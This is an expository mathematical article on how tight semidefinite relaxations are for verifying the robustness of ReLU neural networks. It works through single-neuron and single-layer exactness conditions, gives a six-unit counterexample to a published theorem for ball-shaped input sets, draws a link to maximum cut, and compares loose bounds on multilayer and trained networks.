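The same thing happens on every interval in the second case of the formula. For one unit, the interval constraint only requires the mean squared distance of z from the centre to be at most R². The optimal matrix puts most or some of its weight on z = m, where the unit is off and the distance is zero. It puts the remaining weight, R²/(4m²), on the mirror image z = |m|, at distance 2|m|. The mean squared distance is then exactly R², and the mean output is R²/(4|m|). The mirror image lies outside the interval exactly when R < 2|m|. The matching certificate,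 with a = |m|, is

R²/(4a) − h = [(z + a − 2h)² + (R² − (z + a)²) − 4h(h − z)]/(4a).

Interval arithmetic would show that a unit on [−2, 0] is always inactive, so a verifier could replace its output with 0. But undecided units can have a gap too. On [−2.5, 0.5], the centre is still −1 and R is 1.5, so the relaxation gives 2.25/4 = 0.5625, while the true maximum is 0.5.

| Range of z | True maximum of h | Plain degree-one bound |
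|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 3 | 3 |
| [−3, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| [−2.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| [−2, 0] | 0 | 0.25 |
| [−3, −1] | 0 | 0.125 |

The gap is (2a − R)²/(4a) when a < R < 2a, and R²/(4a) when R ≤ a. For a fixed width, it is therefore largest when the interval ends at zero, where it equals R/4, or one eighth of the width.

### The single-neuron theorem

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* gives a sufficient condition for exactness when the network computes max(x + b, 0) for one input x in an interval with centre x̂. If x̂ ≥ −b, the relaxation has a rank-one optimal solution for both the largest and the smallest output, so both bounds are exact. The theorem is stated for DeepSDP, but with one neuron there are no pairs of units to constrain, so DeepSDP reduces to the plain degree-one relaxation.

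The centre of the pre-activation's interval is m = x̂ + b, so the theorem's condition is m ≥ 0. This is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the interval [−3, 1] has m = −1 and half-width R = 2, and the relaxation still gives the true maximum because R = 2|m|.

The proof splits the optimisation into two stages. The inner stage fixes the output vector **h** and finds, among the pre-activation vectors **z** that could have produced it, the one closest to the centre m**e**. The ReLU constraints allow **z** if **e**·**z** ≤ **e**·**h** and **z**·**h** ≥ |**h**|². The outer stage then optimises the projection of **h** onto **e**, subject to **e**·**h** ≥ 0 and to the inner distance being at most R. Zhang earlier used a similar split but fixed the input first.

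If m ≥ 0, the closest **z** is **h** itself. To see this, take any allowed **z** and compute

(**z** − **h**)·(m**e** − **h**) = m(**e**·**z** − **e**·**h**) − (**z**·**h** − |**h**|²).

The first constraint makes the first term at most zero, and the second makes the bracket after the minus sign nonnegative, so the whole expression is at most zero. This means the directions from **h** to **z** and from **h** to the centre form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so **z** cannot be closer to the centre than **h** is.

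In the outer stage, **h** must now lie in the ball of radius R around m**e** and have a nonnegative projection onto **e**. The point of this ball furthest along **e** is (m + R)**e**. The vector **z** equals this point, so both are collinear with **e** and the solution has rank one.

If m is negative, the first term can be positive and the argument fails. For the interval [−2, 0], for example, the optimal vectors in a plane with **e** = (1, 0) are **h** = (¼, √3/4) and **z** = (−½, √3/2), and the centre is (−1, 0). The squared distance from the centre to **z** is 1, which is just close enough, but the squared distance to **h** is 1.75, so **h** could not serve as the pre-activation vector.

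In their later work on order 2, Azuma and colleagues restate the single-neuron result without the condition on the centre. The condition can't simply be dropped at order 1, as the interval [−2.5, 0.5] shows, but order 2 gives an exact certificate for the maximum output of a single undecided unit on any interval.

### Comparison with the triangle relaxation

For a single undecided unit, the triangle relaxation always gives the true maximum of h, because its highest point is the corner (u, u). The plain degree-one relaxation can therefore be looser than the linear one. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, write that the semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the linear one for ReLU networks. They also point out that their semidefinite program, unlike their linear program, has no pre-activation bounds, and this difference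 is enough to make the semidefinite relaxation the looser one for a single unit. With several units, the semidefinite relaxation can be tighter because it relates the units to each other, as in the two-unit example, where it gave 2.41 and the triangle relaxation gave 3.

We can draw the whole region that the plain relaxation allows in the plane of z and h. For a fixed value of z, the longest vector in the ball has squared length R² − m² + 2mz, so

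h ≤ ½(z + √(R² − m² + 2mz)).

For an undecided unit, this curve and the triangle's upper edge share the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). If m = 0, the square root is constant and the curve is the edge. Otherwise, the curve is strictly concave and lies above the edge between the endpoints. The lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, are the same in both relaxations. The plain relaxation thus contains the whole triangle and, unless the interval is symmetric about zero, some points outside it.

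To measure the difference, we maximise in the direction of the upper edge. The slope of the edge is u/(u − l) = ½ + m/(2R), so the objective is h minus this slope times z. On the triangle its maximum is (R² − m²)/(2R). In the plain relaxation we can substitute h = ½(p + r) and z = p, which turns the objective into r/2 − mp/(2R). The ball constraint gives mp ≥ ½(r² + m² − R²), and therefore

r/2 − mp/(2R) ≤ [2R² − m² − (r − R)²]/(4R).

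The right side is largest at r = R, where it equals (2R² − m²)/(4R), and p = m/2 attains this value. This maximum exceeds the triangle's value by m²/(4R).

This excess is positive even when the centre is positive and the maximum of h is exact. On [−1, 3], the upper edge is h = ¾(z + 1), which gives 1.125 at z = ½, but the plain relaxation allows h to reach 1.25 there. If a network's output is h − ¾z, its true maximum is 0.75, but the plain relaxation gives 0.875. The single-neuron theorem only bounds h, so it doesn't cover this objective.

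Without pre-activation bounds, the plain degree-one relaxation also gains less than the linear relaxation when a verifier splits the inputs by the sign of each pre-activation. For networks with one hidden layer, Anderson and colleagues prove that splitting by the sign of every pre-activation makes the linear relaxation exact. On [−2, 0.1], the true maximum is 0.1 and the degree-one relaxation gives about 0.29. After a split at zero, its bound on [−2, 0] is still 0.25 unless the verifier replaces the inactive unit with 0. For the semidefinite relaxation, Anderson and colleagues instead split along an input coordinate and show that a uniform grid minimises their worst-case measure of how far the solution is from rank one. With one unit, cutting the interval into k equal parts limits the gap to R/(4k).

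### Adding an activation bound

If we know that the output of a unit is at most u, where u ≥ 0, we can add the constraint h(u − h) ≥ 0. In the matrix it becomes H ≤ uh, which implies h ≤ u in the same way as the quadratic box constraint keeps each input between its limits. When u > 0, the certificate is

u − h = (u − h)²/u + h(u − h)/u.

On [−2.5, 0.5], the matrix that gave 0.5625 has H = h = 0.5625, which violates H ≤ 0.5h. On [−2, 0], the output bound is 0, so the constraint forces H and h to be 0. With this constraint, the relaxation gives the true maximum in both cases.

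For a single unit, the added bound is already the answer. Adding such bounds is not circular in a network, because the objective combines the outputs of many units. Interval arithmetic can bound each unit's output, but the maximum of the combination remains unknown.

The same constraint restores the upper edge of the triangle when m ≤ 0. On [−3, 1], for example, the edge is 3 + z − 4h ≥ 0, and it follows from

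3 + z − 4h = ¼(3 + z − 4h)² + ¼(z + 3)(1 − z) + 2h(1 − h) − 2h(h − z).

The term 2h(1 − h) is the activation bound. Without it, the relaxation allows h to exceed the edge by as much as 1/8.

When m > 0, the activation bound on h does not change the excess. On [−1, 3], for example, the matrix that exceeds the edge by 1/8 has h = 1.25 and H = 2.5, so it satisfies H ≤ 3h = 3.75. A verifier can remove this matrix by adding the upper edge as a linear constraint.

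## When is it exact for a whole hidden layer?

For a single unit, the bound depends only on the pre-activation interval. For a layer, it also depends on how the units share inputs, and the relaxation can be loose for the layer even if it is exact for each unit alone. Researchers have proved it exact for layers whose units share no inputs, and for layers with shared inputs when the objective is the distance to an input with a given output. Restricting the input set to a ball does not make the relaxation exact for every weight matrix, and a network with two inputs and six hidden units is a counterexample.

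### Units that share no inputs

Suppose the input set is a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, so that hidden unit i computes max(wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, 0). The objective c·h is then a sum of terms that share no variables, and the constraints of the plain relaxation relate **x**ᵢ and **h**ᵢ only to each other and to **e**. We can therefore optimise each pair separately, and the bound for the layer is the sum of the bounds for its units.

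*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* uses this reduction to derive exactness for a box with diagonal weights. The proof applies the single-neuron result to each unit, which requires the centre of the pre-activation interval to be nonnegative. This assumption is missing from the statement of the layer theorem, but the theorem needs some such condition. For example, if 100 units compute max(xᵢ, 0) with every xᵢ in [−2.5, 0.5], the true maximum of the sum of their outputs is 50, but the relaxation gives 56.25.

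The layer's bound is exact when every unit with a positive output weight has u ≥ −l/3, where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the unit's pre-activation. By the single-unit formula, such a unit causes no gap if and only if this inequality holds. Units with negative output weights never cause a gap, because the relaxation always finds the true minimum of one unit.

As Azuma and colleagues point out, diagonal weights are a special case of layers in which no two undecided units share an input. If no two units share an input, whether undecided or not, the relaxation splits as before. Each unit can still have several inputs, because only the interval of its pre-activation matters. But in an ordinary fully connected layer every unit takes every input, so this result applies to very few trained networks.

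### The nearest input with a given output

Zhang allowed units to share inputs but studied a different optimisation problem. The exact attack problem is to find the input x closest to a given input x̂ for which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Zhang reports that the relaxation of this problem is often loose in practice. He therefore kept the objective but replaced the condition on the scores with |h − ĥ| ≤ ρ, which keeps the hidden outputs h close to a target ĥ. He calls this the least-squares restriction of the attack problem.

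For one unit with pre-activation x, the restricted problem is to minimise |x − x̂| subject to |max(x, 0) − ĥ| ≤ ρ. In the relaxation, x and h become vectors, and Zhang eliminates **h** first. For a given **x**, the vector **h** lies in a cap of the ball with centre **x**/2 and radius |**x**|/2. If the target ĥ**e** is above this cap, its distance to the cap is |ĥ**e** − **x**/2| − |**x**|/2. Requiring this distance to be at most ρ, and doubling both sides, gives

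|2ĥ**e** − **x**| − |**x**| ≤ 2ρ.

Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form one branch of a hyperbola. The two fixed points are the origin and 2ĥ**e**. If ĥ > ρ > 0, the branch bends around the origin and crosses the **e** axis at its tip, (ĥ − ρ)**e**. The inequality excludes the region inside the bend. If x̂ is below ĥ − ρ, solving the relaxation means finding the point on or outside the branch nearest to x̂**e**.

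The true answer is the tip, since ĥ − ρ is the smallest input whose output is close enough to the target. The relaxation is therefore exact if x̂**e** is nearer to the tip than to any other point on the branch. Zhang proves that this happens when

ĥ − x̂ < ĥ²/ρ.

Subtracting ρ from both sides turns the left side into the distance from x̂**e** to the tip, and the right side into (ĥ² − ρ²)/ρ, the hyperbola's radius of curvature at the tip. A circle around x̂**e** that passes through the tip stays inside the bend if its radius is smaller than the radius of curvature. A larger circle crosses the branch on both sides of the tip, so some points on the branch away from the **e** axis are closer to x̂**e** than the tip is, and the relaxation is loose.

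Let ĥ = 1 and x̂ = −1. The relaxation is exact for ρ < ½, and also for ρ ≥ 1, because x̂ itself is then allowed and the distance is zero. In between it is loose. At ρ = 0.8, for example, the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives √1.08, about 1.04. If p is the coordinate of **x** along **e** and r is the length of **x**, the hyperbola condition becomes p + 0.8r ≥ 0.36. The squared distance to −**e** is r² + 2p + 1, which is smallest at r = 0.8 and p = −0.28.

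### Zhang's theorem for one hidden layer

With several units, each unit contributes its own hyperboloid, and the relaxation projects the input onto the region that satisfies all of them. Zhang no longer has an exact characterisation here, but he proves a sufficient condition. Let the layer compute max(Wx, 0), with zero biases. The relaxation is exact, with a unique rank-one solution, if one of these holds:

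- ρ ≥ |max(Wx̂, 0) − ĥ|;
- ρ < ĥₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)), and every entry of Wx̂ − ĥ is smaller in absolute value than ĥₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ).

Here ĥₘᵢₙ is the smallest entry of the target, and κ is the squared largest singular value of W times the largest absolute row sum of (WWᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so the second condition requires at least as many inputs as units. The condition also becomes very restrictive when two weight vectors are nearly parallel. For two weight vectors of length one at an acute or right angle θ, κ equals (1 + cos θ)/(1 − cos θ). At 90 degrees, κ is 1 and ρ must be below a quarter of ĥₘᵢₙ. At 60 degrees, κ is 3 and the limit is an eighth of ĥₘᵢₙ. At 10 degrees, κ is about 131 and the limit is roughly 1/263 of ĥₘᵢₙ.

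Zhang's assumptions, which he describes as mild, cover only cases in which the original problem is already easy. Under the first condition, x̂ already meets the target, so the answer is zero. Under the second, ρ is smaller than every entry of ĥ, so every allowed output is positive and every unit is active. The ReLUs can then be dropped, which leaves the convex problem of finding the nearest x with |Wx − ĥ| ≤ ρ. The result is still informative because the relaxation finds the answer without any constraint that fixes the units as active, whereas in the one-unit example it can miss the answer even when the unit must be active.

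Zhang's experiments suggest that the relaxation for this problem is exact well beyond the proven cases, at least for one layer. He used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and took each target from the hidden outputs of another image. The dense layer had 50 units and 49 inputs, and the convolutional layer had 16 filters on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Both layers had more units than inputs, so the second condition applies to neither. Zhang counted the relaxation as exact if the largest eigenvalue of the moment matrix was over 1,000 times the second largest. He reports a success rate of 100% for the convolutional layer, while the dense layer failed most often at intermediate values of ρ.

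### Why the theorem does not cover linear outputs

Verification maximizes a linear function c·h over a set of inputs, whereas Zhang's theorem concerns the smallest distance to a ball of outputs. The original attack problem is much closer to verification because its condition on the scores is linear. If the input set is a ball of radius ε around x̂, the relaxation allows c·h to reach a threshold t exactly when the relaxed distance from x̂ to the inputs with c·h ≥ t is at most ε. Both statements mean that some allowed moment matrix satisfies the same two inequalities.

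The restricted problem approaches the linear one as ρ grows, because a very large ball is nearly a half-space near any point of its boundary. To keep that boundary in place as the radius increases, the centre ĥ has to move away. Its distance from the origin is then about ρ, so no entry of ĥ can be much larger than ρ. But the second condition requires every entry to exceed 2(1 + κ)ρ, which is at least 4ρ because κ is at least 1. For large ρ only the first condition can hold, and then the answer is zero, so the theorem gives no useful exactness result for a linear output.

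Zhang tested this limit on a layer of 50 units. The relaxation was infeasible for ρ below 0.07, exact from 0.07 to 0.4, loose from 0.4 to 60, and exact again from 60 on. In the loose range, the input he recovered missed the target ball, but the network still misclassified it. A loose relaxation can therefore help find a valid attack, although it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists.

### The claim for ball-shaped input sets

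For linear outputs, DeepSDP is exact for any layer if the input set is a ball, according to Theorem 5.6 of *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. The paper's conclusion calls this case tight "without any assumptions".

In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the single-unit example on [−2.5, 0.5] contradicts the claim. Adding the single-neuron condition on the centre does not make the theorem true, as the following example shows. The example and the results we derive from it below are our own calculations.

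Take three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, √3/2).

The network has six hidden units, with weight vectors w₁, −w₁, w₂, −w₂, w₃ and −w₃. All biases are zero, the output is the sum of the units, and the input set is the disc |x| ≤ 1. Every pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], so every centre is zero and the single-neuron condition holds.

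Since max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0) = |z|, the network computes |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|. This output is the largest value of (±w₁ ± w₂ ± w₃)·x over all choices of signs, so its maximum over the disc is the length of the longest signed sum. The sum w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = (2, 0) has the greatest length, so the true maximum is 2, and the input (1, 0) attains it.

For the relaxation, let **e** = (1, 0, 0) and choose the input vectors

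**x**₁ = (0, 1/√2, 0), **x**₂ = (0, 0, 1/√2).

Their squared lengths add up to 1, as the disc constraint requires. Each of the six pre-activation vectors **z** is perpendicular to **e** and has length 1/√2. For each unit, let **h** = ½(**z** + |**z**|**e**), the point of the unit's ball furthest along **e**. This choice satisfies all the ReLU constraints, and the relaxation assigns the unit an output of 1/(2√2), about 0.354. The six outputs add up to 3/√2, about 2.121. The relaxation assigns the input the value (0, 0), where the real network outputs 0.

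No allowed matrix gives more. For any unit with pre-activation z and output h, and any number λ > 0,

λh = ¼(λ + z)² − ¼(λ + z − 2h)² + h(h − z).

The last term is zero and the subtracted square is nonnegative, so λh ≤ ¼(λ + z)². Adding the same inequality for the unit with pre-activation −z shows that the pair's total output is at most (λ² + z²)/(2λ). Set λ = 1/√2 and add up the three pairs. Since (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + (w₃·x)² = (3/2)|x|², the sum is at most

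(3/(2√2))(1 + |x|²) ≤ 3/√2.

Every step uses only squares, the ReLU equations and the disc constraint, so the steps together form a degree-one certificate. The relaxation's value is therefore exactly 3/√2, about 6% above the true maximum.

DeepSDP may also include an inequality for each pair of units, but these inequalities do not remove the gap. In the solution above, all the pre-activation vectors have the same length, so if two of them differ by **d**, the corresponding hidden vectors differ by **d**/2. The left side of the pairwise inequality is then −|**d**|²/4, which is at most zero, as required.

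### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof of the ball theorem uses the same two stages as the single-neuron proof. The inner stage holds some vectors fixed, and the multipliers in its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions depend on those vectors. The outer stage varies the vectors, but Lemma 5.5 keeps the multipliers constant, which changes the outer problem. A solution collinear with **e** can be optimal for this changed problem without being optimal for the relaxation.

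The Optimization Online page for the preprint *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* has no correction, and the abstract there still includes the ellipsoidal case. A journal version, *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks with Tight Semidefinite Relaxations*, appeared in *Computational Optimization and Applications* in 2026. Azuma and colleagues restate the ellipsoidal result in their July 2026 paper on order 2, but only for a single unit, which is all their new proof needs. The introduction to that paper still lists the ellipsoidal case among the established results for one-layer networks, without the single-unit restriction.

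### How loose paired units can be on a ball

The six-unit network belongs to a larger family for which we can bound the gap. Let the hidden units come in pairs with weight vectors wₖ and −wₖ, with zero biases, and let the output be the sum of all units. The inputs range over the ball |x| ≤ 1 in any number of dimensions. The network then computes the sum of the |wₖ·x|. In the relaxation, each pair contributes at most |**z**ₖ|, as in the earlier example of |z| on [−1, 1], and the choice of hidden vectors in the six-unit example attains this. Let Z be the matrix of inner products of the input vectors. Then |**z**ₖ|² = wₖᵀZwₖ, and the ball constraint says that the trace of Z, the sum of its diagonal entries, is at most 1. The relaxation's value is therefore

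V = max Σ √(wₖᵀZwₖ), over positive semidefinite matrices Z with trace 1.

If Z has rank one, it equals xxᵀ for some x of length one, and the sum is the network's output at x. The gap comes only from matrices of higher rank.

We can compare V with the true maximum T by drawing a random input g from the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Z, where Z is optimal. Each wₖ·g is then normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation √(wₖᵀZwₖ), so its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation. The network's mean output is therefore √(2/π)V.

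The input g may lie outside the ball, but multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output at g is therefore at most T|g|. The mean of |g|² is the trace of Z, which is 1, so the mean of |g| is at most 1 and the mean output is at most T. Combining the two statements gives √(2/π)V ≤ T, or

V ≤ √(π/2)·T ≈ 1.253·T.

The relaxation's bound can therefore exceed the true value by at most about 25% on these networks, regardless of the number of units. By comparison, the triangle relaxation on the six-unit network allows every unit to output ½ at x = 0 and gives a bound of 3.

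For evenly spaced unit weight vectors in the plane, the gap grows with the number of pairs. With K pairs, the true maximum is 1/sin(90°/K), the degree-one bound is K/√2, and the triangle bound is K.

| Pairs of units | True maximum | Plain degree-one bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.121 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.613 | 2.828 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.864 | 4.243 | 6 |

As K grows, the ratio of the degree-one bound to the true value approaches π/(2√2), about 1.11. With more inputs, weight vectors spread evenly over a sphere give larger ratios, about 1.15 in three dimensions and 1.22 in ten. The ratio tends to √(π/2) as the dimension grows, so no smaller constant bounds the ratio for the whole family.

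The constant depends on the output weights being positive. Take a single input z in [−1, 1] and two identical pairs of units, where each pair's outputs sum to |z|, and subtract the second pair's outputs from the first's. The network's output is then always zero. In the plain relaxation, let **z** be a unit vector perpendicular to **e**. Both units of the first pair can then output ½ while both units of the second pair output 0, which gives a bound of 1. No constant factor can relate this bound to the true maximum of 0. This is consistent with the hardness result of Froese and colleagues for approximating the maximum.

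A box can also produce a larger gap than a ball. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, take four units with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their outputs add up to |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, whose maximum is 2. The relaxation allows **x**₁ and **x**₂ to be perpendicular unit vectors, in which case **x**₁ + **x**₂ and **x**₁ − **x**₂ both have length √2, so it gives 2√2, about 41% above the true maximum. For paired units on a centred box, Grothendieck's inequality, a classical theorem of functional analysis, keeps the ratio of the relaxation's value to the true maximum below 1.79 for every choice of weights.

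### The link to maximum cut

The maximum-cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the two groups. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all graphs, and the problem is NP-hard.

We can turn any graph into a paired network of the kind above, with one input per edge and one pair of units per vertex. For each edge, the weight vector of one endpoint has a +1 and that of the other has a −1. All other entries are 0. Suppose we split the vertices into two groups and let the sign sₖ be 1 for each vertex k in one group and −1 for each vertex in the other. The entry of Σ sₖwₖ for an edge is then ±2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise, so the squared length of this sum is four times the number of edges cut.

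The true maximum T of a paired network on the unit ball is the length of the longest signed sum, as in the six-unit example. If c is the largest number of edges that any division cuts, then T = 2√c.

An exact relaxation would therefore give us c. A solver needs only modest accuracy to distinguish consecutive values of 2√c, and the semidefinite program has polynomial size. If the relaxation were exact on a ball for every weight matrix, we could solve maximum cut in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. So even without the six-unit example, we would have strong reason to doubt Theorem 5.6. The same argument applies to any relaxation solvable in polynomial time, including the degree-two relaxation.

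The relaxation's gap also has an interpretation in terms of graphs. The squared true maximum is the largest value of

Σ sₖsₗ(wₖ·wₗ), summed over all k and l,

where every sₖ is 1 or −1. The relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors **y**ₖ and each product sₖsₗ with the inner product **y**ₖ·**y**ₗ. To see this, note that |**z**ₖ| is the largest value of **y**ₖ·**z**ₖ over unit vectors **y**ₖ. If we fix these vectors and optimise over the input vectors first, the squared value V² becomes the largest value of Σ (**y**ₖ·**y**ₗ)(wₖ·wₗ).

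For a graph, this is four times the value of the semidefinite program that Goemans and Williamson used in 1995 to approximate maximum cut. Zhang cites their work as the basis of his geometric technique. In a triangle, the best unit vectors point 120 degrees apart, so each edge counts as ¾ of a cut edge and the total is 9/4. The true maximum cut is 2, so the ratio is 9/8, the square of the ratio (3/√2)/2 in the six-unit example. The two networks are the same up to a rotation, a factor of √2 in the weights and the order of units within each pair.

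Goemans and Williamson proved that the optimal value of their program exceeds the maximum cut by a factor of at most about 1.14. Taking the square root shows that the degree-one bound is at most about 7% too high for any network built from a graph in this way. Nesterov's 1997 bound covers all paired networks. He showed that replacing signs with unit vectors increases the maximum of a positive semidefinite quadratic form by a factor of at most π/2. The square root of π/2 is the constant from the Gaussian argument.

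The comparison with signs also shows that the relaxation is exact for a paired layer if we can replace some of the wₖ with −wₖ so that no two of the resulting vectors form an obtuse angle. Each replacement only swaps the two units in a pair. After these replacements, every wₖ·wₗ is nonnegative, and no inner product of unit vectors exceeds 1, so setting every **y**ₖ to the same unit vector gives the largest possible sum. Setting every sign to 1 gives the same sum, so the gap is zero.

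Any layer with two pairs of units passes this test, and so does any layer whose pairs have mutually perpendicular weight vectors. Among the networks built from graphs, those whose graph is bipartite (some division of the vertices cuts every edge) pass. The six-unit network fails because the product of its three inner products, w₁·w₂, w₁·w₃ and w₂·w₃, is negative, and reversing any one vector changes the sign of two of them, which leaves the product negative.

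## How loose is it on trained networks with several layers?

The degree-one relaxation is usually loose on networks with two or more hidden layers, and how loose depends heavily on how the network was trained. It can still be much tighter than relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. On networks with ten or more layers, solvers often fail to compute the bound.

### From one layer to the next

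Apply a ReLU twice, so that h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(h₁, 0). The second ReLU changes nothing, because h₁ is never negative. Let x range over [−3, 1], so that the true maximum is 1. The plain relaxation gives exactly 1 for a single ReLU on this interval, but for the two in a row it gives 1.125. (The calculations for this chain are our own.)

In a plane with **e** = (1, 0), the relaxation attains 1.125 at

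**x** = (0, √3), **h**₁ = (¾, 3√3/4), **h**₂ = (9/8, 3√3/8).

The largest output the second ReLU allows is ½(**e**·**h**₁ + |**h**₁|), which depends on both the projection of **h**₁ onto **e** and its length. Exactness in the first layer only guarantees that the projection is at most 1. Here the projection is 0.75 and the length is 1.5, so the output can reach their average, 1.125. This vector did not loosen the bound when h₁ was the output, because its projection is below 1, but the second layer can add half the difference between its length and its projection to the output.

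No allowed matrix gives more than 9/8, because

9/8 − h₂ = ⅔(h₂ − ½h₁ − ¾)² + ⅓(¾(1 + x) − h₁)² + (3/16)(x + 3)(1 − x) − ½h₁(h₁ − x) − ⅔h₂(h₂ − h₁).

The bound gets worse as the chain gets longer, rising from about 1.30 for three ReLUs to 1.77 for ten and approaching 2. Each extra ReLU lets the solution turn a little further towards **e**, and many small turns lose less length than one large turn.

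Adding an activation bound fixes the relaxation on this chain. Interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≤ 1, and the constraint h₁(1 − h₁) ≥ 0 then keeps |**h**₁| at most 1. No later vector can be longer, so the relaxation gives 1 at any depth.

In wider networks, the available activation bounds get looser with depth. For example, suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes max(x₁ + x₂ + 2, 0) and max(x₁ − x₂ + 2, 0). Both units are always active, with outputs between 0 and 4. If a unit in the next layer adds these outputs and subtracts 4, its pre-activation is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it doesn't account for the x₂ terms cancelling. Another pair of layers like this, with biases large enough to keep the units active, makes the interval four times too wide. Wider activation bounds allow longer hidden vectors, which can increase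 the next layer's output.

### Zhang's argument and experiments

Zhang explains the looseness with the least-squares problem from the previous section, which is to find the input closest to x̂ whose output is within ρ of a target ĥ. He also applies the ReLU a second time, which doesn't change the true answer.

With one ReLU, the hidden vector **h** must lie in the ball of radius ρ around ĥ**e**. With two, only the second hidden vector must lie in that ball. Eliminating it leaves a condition on the first hidden vector:

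|2ĥ**e** − **h**| − |**h**| ≤ 2ρ.

This is the hyperbola that previously restricted the input, moved one layer into the network.

Suppose x̂ is negative and ĥ is greater than ρ. For a fixed **h** at angle θ to **e**, the closest allowed input vector is at distance |**h**| − x̂ cos θ from x̂**e**. Since −x̂ is positive, turning **h** away from **e** reduces the second term. On the ball, turning **h** also lengthens it, which can outweigh the reduction. On the hyperbola, the length grows more slowly, so the closest solution is more likely to be off the axis.

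Zhang's explanation is geometric, and we can turn it into an exact condition. The relaxation of one ReLU is exact if −x̂ < ĥ(ĥ − ρ)/ρ. For two ReLUs, we find that the requirement is −x̂ ≤ ĥ(ĥ − ρ)/(ĥ + ρ), which is much stricter when ρ is small. With ĥ = 1 and x̂ = −1, the first condition holds for every ρ below ½, while the second fails for every ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.4, the true distance is 1.6, but the relaxation of the two-ReLU network gives about 1.43.

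Zhang does prove exactness for any number of layers in one case, when x̂ already meets the target and the distance is zero.

His experiments from the previous section also covered deeper layers. The dense network has two more layers of 50 units, and the convolutional network has a second layer of 32 filters followed by 100 fully connected units. He cut off each network after its second or third layer and repeated the test. On the convolutional network, the relaxation's success rate fell from 100% with one layer to 0% with two or more. On the dense network, the relaxation was also generally exact with one layer and loose with more, until ρ became large enough to make the answer zero.

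The result for the convolutional network relies on a local search that can miss an exact solution. Zhang reports that in his experience the search succeeds whenever the relaxation is exact, but he has no guarantee. The success rates also don't measure the size of the gap, since a relaxation off by 1% counts as a failure as much as one off by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues compared bounds directly in 2026 and found that the standard semidefinite relaxation left significant gaps to the exact optimum across 100 ReLU networks.

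### The 2018 measurements

For image classifiers, researchers usually measure looseness by comparing two error rates on test images. The certified error is the share of images for which the verifier cannot prove that the classification is correct and robust. The attack error is the share that the network misclassifies under a known attack. The true worst-case error lies between the two, so the gap between them reflects both the looseness of the relaxation and any failure of the attack.

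Raghunathan and colleagues tested their semidefinite relaxation on three networks trained without it. They trained one adversarially, by repeatedly searching for harmful perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD) and training on the results. Earlier certificates for such networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, covered only small perturbations, such as a change of 0.05 per pixel. They obtained the first non-trivial certificate for a moderate-size network of this kind at 0.1 per pixel. In concurrent work, Tjeng and Tedrake reached the same perturbation size with an exact mixed-integer solver.

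Other researchers had trained networks to minimise the bound from a particular relaxation, which usually makes that relaxation give good certificates. Even on these networks, the semidefinite relaxation certified more than the relaxation used in training. The older relaxations were loose on any network not trained for them, so they depend much more on the training method than the semidefinite relaxation does.

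The speed of exact solvers also depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues note that mixed-integer verification is fast on networks trained against a linear relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones. Results on a single network therefore aren't enough to judge a verifier, because training may have made that network easy for it to verify.

### Random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that, for networks with random weights, the linear bound exceeds the semidefinite one by a factor that grows as the square root of the dimension. The vector picture gives a short derivation. Suppose a network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and n hidden units, every weight is chosen at random to be +1 or −1, and the output is the sum of the hidden units.

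Each pre-activation ranges over [−n, n], so the triangle relaxation allows every unit to output n/2 when all the inputs are zero. The linear bound is therefore at least n²/2.

The degree-one bound is the largest value of ½(**e**·Σ**z**ᵢ + Σ|**z**ᵢ|). For large n, the largest singular value of the weight matrix is about 2√n, and the squared lengths of the input vectors add up to at most n. The squared lengths of the **z**ᵢ therefore add up to at most about 4n², so Σ|**z**ᵢ| is at most about 2n^1.5 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In **e**·Σ**z**ᵢ, each input's coefficient is the sum of one column of the matrix. These sums have an average absolute value of about 0.8√n, so this term is at most about 0.8n^1.5. Adding the two terms and halving shows that the degree-one bound is at most about 1.4n^1.5.

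Setting each input to the sign of its column sum shows that the true maximum is at least about 0.8n^1.5. So the degree-one bound is less than twice the true maximum, while the linear bound becomes arbitrarily loose as n grows. With 100 inputs and 100 units, the true maximum is at least about 800, the degree-one bound is at most about 1,400, and the linear bound is over 5,000.

This comparison covers one hidden layer with positive output weights. It explains why relating the units can help so much, but it does not predict the gap on a trained network, because trained weights are not random.

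### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked whether better algorithms could close the gap left by linear verifiers. Their framework covers every relaxation that replaces a layer's activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on each unit. For ReLUs, the tightest of these is the triangle relaxation, so no verifier in this class can give a better bound than its optimum.

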